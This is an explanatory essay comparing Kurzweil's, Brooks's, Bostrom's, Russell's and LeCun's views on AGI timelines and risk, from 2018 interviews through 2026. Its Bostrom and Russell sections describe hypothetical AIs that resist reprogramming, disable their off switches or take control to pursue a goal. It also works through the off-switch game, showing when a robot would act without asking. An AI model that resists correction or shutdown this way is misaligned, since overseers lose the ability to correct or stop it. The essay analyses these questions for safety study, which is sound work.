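Ford suggested that critics sometimes unfairly called Kurzweil a Pollyanna. Kurzweil answered that he had written more about the downsides than anyone, decades before Musk or Hawking. His 1999 book discussed existential risk from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which led the computer scientist Bill Joy to write the article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Kurzweil's model for handling such risks was the Asilomar conference on biotechnology, where scientists had agreed on safety standards about 40 years earlier. He said that biotechnology had since harmed almost nobody. He thought the principles from AI researchers' own Asilomar meeting needed more work and should be a high priority.

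On the alignment problem, Kurzweil said the key issue was that "humans don't all have aligned goals with each other." He saw AI as a tool that extends human reach, like a stick used to get at a high branch. He thought people had already merged with it, since a phone might as well be part of the body, and would do so more directly in the 2030s, when tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain's outer layer to a synthetic one in the cloud. He predicted that by 2045 this would multiply human intelligence a billionfold, or 30 doublings, a change he calls the singularity. He expected steady exponential growth rather than a fast takeoff.

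This answer doesn't cover the years when, on Kurzweil's own timetable, machines would be superhuman but people would not yet have merged with them. He told Ford that AI would reach human level by 2029 and was "immediately going to be superhuman", but the connection to the brain would come only in the 2030s. The comparison with a phone doesn't help with that period, because a phone has no aims of its own and the alignment problem is about systems that do.

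Kurzweil hasn't changed his mind. He now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described machine language as a way of "expanding who we are" and said it "did not come from Mars". He made the same comparison in 2018, when he told Ford that AI wasn't an alien invasion from Mars. He may now be promising a smaller gain, though. The Lifeboat Foundation summary gives a thousandfold increase by 2045, which is ten doublings instead of 30.

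### Brooks's case for slowness

Brooks told Ford that 2200 was "just a guess", but he had long experience of how slowly machines get from the laboratory to customers. At Rethink Robotics, his company at the time, his rule was that it was too early to turn a technology into a product unless a lab had demonstrated it at least 30 years before. He gave self-driving cars as an example. One drove itself at over 55 miles an hour on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and another crossed the United States in 1995 with nobody's hands on the wheel. When Ford mentioned estimates that a driverless equivalent of Uber was about five years away, Brooks called them "totally unrealistic".

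The 30-year rule alone can't explain Brooks's date of 2200. Ford asked when AGI would be achieved, so time spent on deployment shouldn't count. The date depends on Brooks's view that the research itself would take a very long time. He pointed out that researchers had largely written off backpropagation in the 1980s and 1990s, along with about 100 other ideas, and that nobody could have predicted which would succeed. He thought intelligence like an animal's would need hundreds more algorithms. This is a good argument for uncertainty but a weaker one for a late date, because unpredictable breakthroughs can also come early.

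Brooks also thought that people mistake demonstrations for general competence. Japan was famous for its robots, but after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 it couldn't get any into the plant, and iRobot shipped six within 48 hours. Japan had "great videos", he said, but its demonstrations were "cooked, very, very cooked". He meant that an unseen team had prepared one task in one setting, not that the demonstrations were fake. He thought viewers assumed that the machine could do everything a person who performed that task could do.

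Brooks's best illustration is a plastic grabber toy, the kind people use to reach a light bulb. A person using one can do more than any robot hand could in 2018. So the hardware isn't the whole problem, and a video of someone moving a new robot hand through a task proves little. Brooks had recently assembled some IKEA furniture, which he estimated required 200 different dexterous tasks. He guessed that a team working for months with his own robots might get a rough demonstration of one of them.

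Brooks saw the same narrowness in software. He said AlphaGo didn't know what a game was or that people existed. AI programs, he said, had no memory of yesterday and no long-term goals, and each was "an idiot savant living in a sea of now". He made the same point by comparing machines with animals. He told Ford that robots were nowhere near as good as an insect, and his dated predictions included an AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's, in which no day merely repeats another.

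When Ford raised the control problem, Brooks compared people who worry about it to Parisians who saw the first hot-air balloons and feared for the passengers' souls. He said of AGI, "We don't have a clue what it would look like," and expected it to arrive gradually, in a world that had changed along with it. He worried far more about security and privacy, because criminals, governments and lone hackers could already exploit the digital systems people depend on. He wanted laws to regulate what machines may do rather than the technology inside them.

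Gradual arrival would give people time to adapt. But Brooks based his argument for it on robots, which somebody has to manufacture, and software doesn't have that limit. Brooks (2026) himself notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that extra copies of a program cost nothing to make. A dangerous system also wouldn't need wide adoption to do harm.

### The scorecards

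Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter post by a business partner of Kurzweil's, credits him with 86 percent accuracy. That figure depends heavily on who grades the predictions and how. Brooks also grades his own predictions, but he makes his grading easy to check. On January 1, 2018, a few weeks before Ford began his interviews, he published predictions with dates attached about cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

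He labels his predictions "NET" (no earlier than a given year), "BY" (by a given year) or "NIML" (not in his lifetime, or not before 2050). Once a date passes, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not in the way everyone had promised.

The newest review came in late July 2026. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, judged seven predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open and none of those due before 2030. In AI and robotics he has now closed 13 of 20 dates. These are the ones most relevant to AGI, with the verdicts he has put into words:

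| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Lab demo no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 big US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called early |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Seemed to arrive eight years early, but with human help |
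| Robot that carries packages from the van into the house | Lab demo no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right on both |
| Robot that helps the elderly physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
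| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

By Brooks's own rules this is an excellent record, but the rules favor a pessimist, because a "no earlier than" prediction comes true even if the event never happens. Six of the seven early predictions were of this kind, and he scored all six as right. The seventh was for weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and he admitted that he had been too optimistic. He also predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, so the prediction counts as correct, though he concedes that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". His correct predictions show that he was rarely too pessimistic, but not that he knew when things would happen.

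Two verdicts in the table are generous. One is on the "next big thing", because language models are deep learning, even by the definition Brooks accepted in his interview. He also told Ford that something would replace deep learning as the hot topic within ten years, but the hot topic is still deep learning, on a vastly larger scale. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, does admit that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

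The other is the driverless taxi. Brooks told Ford that he didn't know whether he would live to see many self-driving cars in ordinary cities. In 2025 he took two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco. Waymo, Google's sister company, had a license for about 4,000 vehicles there by August 2026. Most passengers would consider these driverless taxis, and Brooks was several years too pessimistic about them.

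However, he has a serious reason for not declaring a plain "miss". The cars still rely on the kind of behind-the-scenes human help he described to Ford, and that help costs money. Remote staff tell the cars what to do when they get confused, and gig workers close doors that customers leave open. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in San Francisco and asked for human confirmation so often that they blocked intersections.

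### Software and robots in late 2026

In *Four Time Scales*, Brooks argues that forecasters confuse processes that move at different speeds. Hype takes months, but new ideas take 10 to 20 years or more to reach a solid lab demonstration. Even software typically takes 20 years to spread widely, and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is special.

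How long language models took to develop depends on where one starts counting. Brooks traces them back to the artificial neurons of 1943 and 1960, which makes them the product of some sixty years of research. In his January scorecard, he named a 2017 paper as the key one and 2023 as the year when everyone accepted the result, a gap of six years.

For software, the evidence now favors Kurzweil. In his January scorecard, Brooks still maintained that a language model gives only "something that sounds like an answer". But METR reported in May that a model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, which Brooks's description doesn't explain. Brooks himself credited coding assistants with "real progress". Opinion has moved too. In a November 2026 debate reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the more skeptical speaker, the forecaster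 Ege Erdil, put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50 percent. Kurzweil's 2029 is therefore a realistic possibility for work done on a computer, though not a certainty, and 2200 looks far too late.

In the same debate, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Explaining to Ford why robots lag, Brooks pointed out that Gordon Moore, whose law about shrinking computer chips inspired much of the talk of exponential progress, wrote in 1965 that the trend didn't apply to things like storing power, which depend on bulk. Brooks added that a robot hand needs better mechanics, skin, touch sensors and control all at once. He also thinks that current training methods ignore forces and inertia, and so treat robots as "apps with legs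 and arms".

In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) called this a golden age for deploying robots, because smartphones and electric scooters have made cameras, motors and batteries cheap. His current company, Robust.AI, has warehouse robots working across North America without remote operators. But he doubts that human-shaped robots will soon have human-like hands. One of his new ten-year predictions is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

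Kurzweil will be wrong about the Turing test if no machine has passed the wager's version by the end of 2029. His 2024 definition of AGI covers anything a human can do, so his AGI forecast would be wrong if no robot could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen by then, however good the software was, though he could still claim success under his 2026 definition.

Brooks's forecast is harder to refute, since a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2200 allows for an earlier arrival. AGI in the 2030s would not strictly contradict it, but would discredit his reasoning, and he would be plainly wrong about robots if dexterous hands were generally available before 2030. Assembling the IKEA kit in a room the robot has never seen would be a good test. The mouse prediction needs a clearer test, because AI agents that keep notes from one day to the next might already seem to qualify. Brooks wrote beside that prediction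 in 2018 that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it.

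## Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell: the argument that advanced AI could escape control

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell both told Ford that people should already be working on the dangers of advanced AI. Kurzweil's answer to those dangers was to merge with AI, and Brooks thought them too remote to describe. Bostrom, a philosopher, explained why a very capable machine with the wrong goal would be hard to stop. Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, agreed and proposed a different way of building such machines. Both were fairly hopeful in 2018. Since then, Russell has turned to governments for help, and Bostrom has written at length about what would be lost by delaying superintelligence.

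### How a harmless goal becomes dangerous

People can misuse any technology, but Bostrom told Ford that very advanced AI might also, in effect, misuse itself. In Packt Publishing's transcript, he starts with a superintelligence that has its own objectives and is extremely good at achieving them. If it is "pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want", it is competing with people and may well win. It could do so without being conscious or resenting its makers.

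His famous illustration is an AI that runs a paperclip factory. At first the AI isn't very bright, and the factory runs better as the AI gets smarter, so the owner keeps improving it and sees no warning of trouble. Eventually the AI works out that it could make far more paperclips by taking control away from people. It could then turn the whole planet into paperclips, or into space probes that would convert the rest of the universe.

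Bostrom called the paperclip example a cartoon. He said almost any goal could replace paperclips, because a machine that truly maximized it would wipe out people and what they care about as a side effect. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) reports that Bostrom invented the example to challenge the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a very clever math nerd. The underlying worry is much older than the current AI boom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, and concluded that its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations from the start.

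In Bostrom's argument, a machine's goal determines what it does with its knowledge. A machine that intelligent would probably know, as critics often object, that nobody wanted a planet of paperclips. But if its only goal were to make paperclips, it would use facts about what people want only to predict when they might interfere.

Ford asked why a superintelligence couldn't change its goal, as people often do. Bostrom replied that it would have to use its present goal to decide whether to change. If the paperclip machine considered making staples instead, it would reject the change because it could predict that the result would be fewer paperclips. Bostrom expected sufficiently capable systems to develop technology for protecting their goals. Before then, he said, a machine at roughly human level might accidentally scramble its goal while trying to make itself a better thinker. He thought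 people's goals were less stable than a superintelligence's would be. "Humans are a mess," he said, because different parts of the mind pull in different directions and a change in hormone levels can change what someone wants.

By the same reasoning, the machine would have a reason to resist an owner who tried to reprogram it or switch it off, because either could result in fewer paperclips. If Bostrom is right, people may have to get the goal right before the machine becomes capable enough to resist correction.

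Bostrom's argument is strongest for a system that pursues one clear objective in everything it does. Language models don't obviously fit that description, because they learn from human writing and the same model can play a miser in one conversation and a philanthropist in the next. However, developers also use reinforcement learning to train them to complete tasks, which probably makes them somewhat more like the system Bostrom describes.

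Ford doubted that "we" want any one thing, since cultures have different values. Bostrom answered that this was a separate, political problem. He said nobody will get the chance to squabble over whose values a machine should follow until someone solves the technical problem of getting it to do what its developers intend.

### Why a race makes it worse

When Ford asked about China, Bostrom said it mattered less which culture developed superintelligence first than whether the developers were competent and had time to be careful. In a tight race they wouldn't have time, because the winner would be whoever "squanders the least effort on safety". He wanted whoever was ahead to be able to pause at the end of development for six months, or maybe a couple of years, to double-check the system and add safeguards before slowly raising its abilities to a superhuman level.

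Ford pointed out that a fast takeoff would give an enormous advantage to whoever got there first, and so encourage a race. Bostrom conceded that this could happen in some scenarios. He proposed that developers credibly commit to using superintelligence for everyone's benefit, so that even the losers of the race would gain tremendously. He argued that since everyone would share the risk, it was fair for everyone to share the gains, perhaps through a basic income. This is the weakest part of his case, because he didn't explain what would make such a promise credible between rivals who distrust each other, and a government that fears military defeat may not be reassured by a share of the profits.

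He nevertheless saw no need in 2018 to regulate superintelligence. "It's still a bit too early to seek involvement from states and governments," he told Ford. He thought nobody knew what to ask them to do, and that premature alarm might even start an arms race, in which people who urged caution and cooperation would lose influence. He favored rules for drones and self-driving cars, but for superintelligence he wanted researchers to get on with the groundwork. He was pleased that the topic had attracted far more talent and money in the previous four years.

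He had thought about the politics in some detail. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), which they were still revising in 2018, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn listed considerations that should carry extra weight in policy if superintelligence came into view. So he advised waiting even though he thought governments could matter later.

### Russell's gorillas and his refusal to give a date

Russell explained the danger by comparing people with gorillas and chimpanzees. Apes beat humans on some mental abilities, such as short-term memory, but their future depends entirely on humans, who make better decisions in the real world. He said people would face the same issue with AGI and had to find a way to avoid the gorillas' fate. Few people hate gorillas, so the comparison also shows that the stronger side can ruin the weaker without hostility. It is less apt in another way, because gorillas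 never had the chance to design humans. People will design AGI, and Russell's hopes depended on that difference.

He expected AGI to arrive unevenly, with machines passing people in one ability after another, and he called such systems "spiky". He didn't think they would stay near human level for long, because once a machine could read at even a modest level, it could read every book ever written.

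When asked for a date, Russell said it was futile to predict when breakthroughs would come, and gave an example from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford expressed the consensus in a speech that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and came up with the nuclear chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford had spoken. When pressed, Russell would say that he expected AGI in his "children's lifetime", but he admitted that this was a hedge, since medicine might extend their lives quite a bit.

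The story is a good warning against confident predictions that something won't happen, but it can't show that a breakthrough is near. Physicists, for example, have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s. Russell had other reasons to expect AGI within decades. He thought researchers understood the missing pieces well enough to describe them, and that more clever people were working on them than ever before.

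Russell named two main abilities that AI still needed to reach human level. The first was understanding language well enough to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, showing the reasoning. The second was planning over long periods. AlphaZero looked 20 or 30 moves ahead, but typing a single paragraph takes tens of millions of signals to the muscles. People cope by planning in large steps, such as "write another chapter", and breaking them down later. Nobody knew how to get machines to invent such steps for themselves.

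Russell told Ford that such breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines. This turned out to be largely wrong for language. Language models can now work through chemistry problems, mainly because companies trained neural networks on far more text with far more computing power. The three-hour software tasks that METR reported in May 2026 suggest that long-range planning has improved in much the same way. Russell's view of the danger doesn't depend on which method produces the breakthroughs, but progress through more data and computing power has left less time to prepare than his answer implied.

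He was much harsher about colleagues who denied the problem. He had collected 25 to 30 of their arguments and told Ford that "they simply do not make any sense". His example was the claim that people could always switch off a dangerous machine, which he compared to saying that beating AlphaZero at Go is no problem because you just put the white pieces in the right place. He suspected that some researchers felt threatened by the thought that AI could be dangerous and looked for reasons to avoid it. Others, he said, now claimed that AI would never succeed, though their field had spent 60 years refuting philosophers who said the same.

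Speculating about people's motives doesn't refute their arguments, and Russell gave Ford few of those arguments in detail. He did have an answer to one of the better ones, Yann LeCun's argument that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone builds in a drive to survive.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell asked Ford to imagine a machine whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine will disable its off switch and perhaps act against anyone who might press it. The machine would do this even though nobody gave it a drive to survive, because it has to stay on to fetch the coffee, just as Bostrom's machine has to stay on to make paperclips.

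Russell thought the mistake was in how researchers define AI. They call a machine intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, so they give it an objective and let it optimize. He said this had worked only because the machines weren't very intelligent and mostly operated in miniature worlds such as a simulated chessboard. As a warning, he cited the "flash crash", in which trading algorithms wiped more than a trillion dollars off the stock market in a few minutes. He said people actually want machines that achieve human objectives, and he proposed designing machines to pursue those objectives without assuming they know what the objectives are.

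A coffee machine built this way would still fetch coffee, but it would allow for the possibility that people care about other things it hasn't learned about. If someone reached for its off switch, that would be evidence that the machine was about to do something they disliked, so it would have a reason to let them switch it off.

Russell also thought that the market would help. A personal assistant that booked its owner into a $20,000-a-night hotel room wouldn't sell, and neither would a domestic robot that cooked the family cat because it understood the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. He compared AI to bridges, since engineers don't treat "doesn't fall down" as an optional feature. The market argument is persuasive for mistakes that customers notice, but less reassuring about Bostrom's factory, where the product works well until it is too capable to correct.

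### The off-switch game

Russell told Ford that the incentive for a machine to let people switch it off was "directly related" to its uncertainty about what they want. He was referring to work with three colleagues. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed a single decision by a robot whose aim is to benefit a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and only the human knows which. The robot has three options:

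- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch. On average this is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows it if U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. So asking is never worse on average than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Asking is useful for the same reason that free information is useful to anyone making a decision.

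Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the action in the bad cases. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, it gains much less from asking:

| | 70 percent sure | 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting without asking | 1 | 9.7 |
| Value of switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
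| Value of asking | 7 | 9.9 |
| Gain from asking | 6 | 0.2 |

At complete certainty the gain is zero. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but no reason to keep it either.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the robot treated the human as a source of random interruptions, like lightning, asking would be worth p·E[U], where p is the chance of no interruption. Asking would then never be better than both acting without asking and switching itself off. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues added a correction to the robot's goal, which could at best make the robot indifferent to its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

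### Where the game breaks down

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Suppose the human in the numerical example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. With the 70 percent robot, the value of asking falls from 7 to 7 − 13e, because the human now blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Asking is still better than acting without asking unless the human is wrong more than 46 percent of the time. With the 99 percent robot, asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so acting without asking is better if the human is wrong even 2 percent of the time.

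Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more kindly, that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from asking is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. So the robot should defer when it is unsure and the human is competent.

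That is sensible for the car and the toddler, but worrying for a superintelligence, which might judge any adult as the car judges the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a human who is only partly rational and sends the robot a signal about what they prefer. In that case, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The practical advice is to avoid building AI on machine learning models that do not account for their own uncertainty.

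The robot also has to be uncertain by roughly the right amount. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats U as a random draw from a probability distribution. In practice, someone has to supply the robot's version of that distribution (its "prior"), and it may be wrong. Suppose the true odds are 70 to 30, the robot puts them at 99 to 1, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so it disables the switch. In fact, acting is worth only 1, and asking would have been worth 6.35. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* likewise assumes that both sides know the prior, which is unlikely outside a model.

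Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable to its owner when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

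Hidden information can strengthen or weaken the case for the switch. If the human knows some crucial fact that the robot doesn't, the switch is useful even to a robot that understands human wishes perfectly. But the robot might instead be able to disable the switch, find out U for itself, and then decide. If it could learn U for certain, this would be worth 7 in the first example, as much as asking a perfect human and more than asking one who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this possibility an important limitation of their model. The robot may also see things that the human can't. Russell co-wrote a 2024 paper showing that, in this version of the game, the robot may do best to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

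All these objections get stronger as the robot learns more. Russell told Ford that the margin of safety disappears as the machine comes to believe that it knows the true objective. As the 2 percent figure shows, a machine can become dangerous well before it is completely certain, so the problem remains even if a well-designed machine would never be completely certain about something as complicated as human wishes.

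The game also assumes that the robot has an explicit list of things the human might want, with a probability for each, and language models have no such list that anyone can inspect or set. The game is therefore best seen as an explanation of why doubt about goals helps. Russell presented it as a result in a "simplified mathematical framework" that only began to address the problem.

### Bostrom since 2018: the case against waiting too long

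Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, which Bostrom called "death by bureaucracy" (Al-Sibai, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, 2025). That year he also published *Deep Utopia*, a book about how people would live if AI solved all their practical problems. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he discusses the same subject, including how people would find purpose if AI did all the work. He had already told Ford that the ultimate goal of technology was in some respects "full unemployment", and that a big part of him was hugely excited about AI, so the book was less of a change of direction than it seemed.

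By 2025 Bostrom thought the world was on track towards AGI. He had already told Ford that progress was faster than he expected. His 2014 book implied that a computer would beat the best Go players in about a decade if progress continued at its recent rate, but it took two years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure aging and most diseases. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, and cites Russell among those who have used it.

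In his simplest calculation, the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence works, and everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would fall to 33 percent.

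Bostrom doesn't present 97 percent as an acceptable risk, and the rest of the paper adds complications. The most important is that waiting gives safety research time to reduce the danger. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and then launch. Here m₀ is the present yearly risk of death (1/40), m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If safety work cuts the danger by 20 percent a year, r is about 0.22 and the rule is to launch at a risk of about 10 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, that means waiting just over three years. If safety work cuts the danger by only 1 percent a year, the rule is to launch at about 69 percent, because people would mostly die of other causes before waiting did them much good.

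That last figure depends heavily on counting only people now alive. Accepting a high chance of extinction can be a good bet for someone with 40 years left and still be a terrible one for humanity if future generations matter. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had called reducing existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set that perspective aside for later work, which "might never get done". When a critic objected in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its standpoint all things considered, but thought it worth examining as one part of a more complicated view.

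In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. That is partly fair, because in many of the scenarios where society can choose how fast to develop AGI, Bostrom's models favor developing it sooner than it would otherwise arrive. But they also often favor a pause of months or a few years once AGI exists and before anyone deploys it fully, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could finally study the actual system and use it to help them.

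This pause would come at the same stage as the one he described to Ford and last about as long. He still prefers that the leading developer pause voluntarily and use up its lead. But he now notes that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is a few months long, so a leader acting alone couldn't pause for the couple of years he mentioned in 2018. A longer pause would require rivals to agree or governments to act.

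He used to argue that it was too early for government action and that nobody knew what to ask for. Without endorsing any particular policy, he now discusses several specific options, including rules that permit AGI only once it meets safety standards, and a temporary halt to large training runs in the United States and China, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centers are idle. His main concern is that governments would carry out such policies badly. A ban might exempt the military, drive the work into secret programs or less cooperative countries, or require so much surveillance that it led towards totalitarian rule. It might also become permanent, which by his figures would result in billions of deaths. He still worries about timing, since a pause that came too soon might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

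According to the description of a May 2026 podcast interview, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), Bostrom favors continuing to build AI "even at the risk of annihilation". By September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, was more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Bostrom also advises going slowly once AGI is close, and that advice applies now if AGI is as close as forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues believe.

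Bostrom's interest in the welfare of AI systems, which the podcast also covered, hasn't changed much either. In 2018, he told Ford that a machine with the mental complexity of a mouse might deserve some of the protection laboratory mice get. He said the subject still sounded crazy, but that it was time to start moving it into ordinary public debate.

### Russell since 2018: from persuading colleagues to asking for laws

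Russell's technical proposal has barely changed. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he expanded it into three principles that were already present in his conversation with Ford: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

Russell has changed his mind more about who has to act. In 2018, he wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons that would require drone and chip manufacturers to report suspiciously large orders, as chemical suppliers already do. He worried that five people in a control room could launch ten million such weapons, because no human has to guide each one. For AGI, though, he relied mainly on persuasion. He hoped that most of the problem would be solved if researchers around the world came to see controllability as part of what "good AI" means and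 customers refused to buy anything else. He recognized that some developers might still ignore safety, which he called the "Dr. Evil" problem.

In July 2023, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that he supported licensing and a national agency for AI. He called for the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules, and for a compulsory off switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. In the off-switch game, the machine leaves its switch alone because it aims to help people and is uncertain what they want. His proposal to the senators would instead make the switch a company's legal duty, which makes sense if companies are building machines without that uncertainty.

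Russell has since stated the same position more strongly. The remarks about Russian roulette that Bostrom cites are from a meeting in Geneva in April 2024. In October 2025, Russell backed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, which he described as a request for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. He thinks developers who admit that their product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't before they build it.

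Bostrom's calculation leaves out who decides to take the risk. Patients can usually refuse surgery, but when Russell talks about Russian roulette, he means that a few companies are taking the risk on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom said much the same to Ford in 2018, when he argued for sharing the benefits of superintelligence because everyone would carry part of the risk "whether we like it or not".

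## Yann LeCun: why he rejects the fear of losing control

Yann LeCun told Ford that AGI would certainly arrive and that nobody needed to worry about it escaping human control. He was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, and he had developed the convolutional network, the type of neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Hinton and Bengio, his partners in reviving deep learning, have since become alarmed about AI, but LeCun hasn't. He came to expect AGI much sooner than he did in 2018, and he remains just as sure that people will control it.

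### Learning by watching

In Packt Publishing's transcript, LeCun called AGI inevitable but said it "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years". The first obstacle, he said, was that machines couldn't learn how the world works by observing it. In their first months, babies learn, mostly by watching, that hidden objects still exist and that things fall. LeCun wanted machines to pick up the same background knowledge through self-supervised learning from sources such as YouTube videos, and he hoped that common sense would emerge.

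He used driving to explain why this mattered. A person can learn to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, because they can predict that turning the wheel at a cliff edge will send the car over. A machine that learns only by trial and error "will have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times". It lacks a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change.

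LeCun guessed that it would take about ten years to find the breakthrough and see its first practical effects. He called the breakthrough the first mountain and said nobody knew how many more were behind it. So most of his estimate of 50 or 100 years allowed for obstacles nobody had seen yet, and there might be few of them.

### Four reasons not to fear a takeover

LeCun argued that wanting to rule the world "is not correlated with intelligence, it's correlated with testosterone", and he thought American politics offered plenty of examples. This is a good answer to films like *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address Bostrom's argument, in which a machine seeks control only because control helps it achieve some other goal. A lack of correlation also wouldn't be very reassuring, since it would mean that more intelligent machines were just as likely to want power as less intelligent ones.

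When Ford put Bostrom's version to him, LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build AGI would start by telling it to make as many paperclips as possible. His better argument was that designers don't have to fix a machine's goals in advance. People are born with instincts to eat, breathe and reproduce, but they learn much of their value system. LeCun thought machines could learn theirs the same way, since parents already know how to teach children right from wrong.

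This has held up fairly well as a prediction about method. Developers train language models on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better, rather than writing down a formula for good behavior, and the models are usually helpful. But children also inherit a capacity for empathy and shame, which machines may lack. Upbringing also fails fairly often. Society copes because badly raised adults are not much more powerful than the people around them, but a badly raised superintelligence would be.

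LeCun also compared people who fear losing control of AI to people worrying about brakes and seat belts before anyone has invented the internal combustion engine. He said the engine is by far the harder invention. In 2018 this was a reasonable argument for waiting, because it's hard to design brakes for an unknown machine. But unlike an engine, a capable AI agent might look for ways around its brakes. The argument also gets weaker as human-level AI gets closer.

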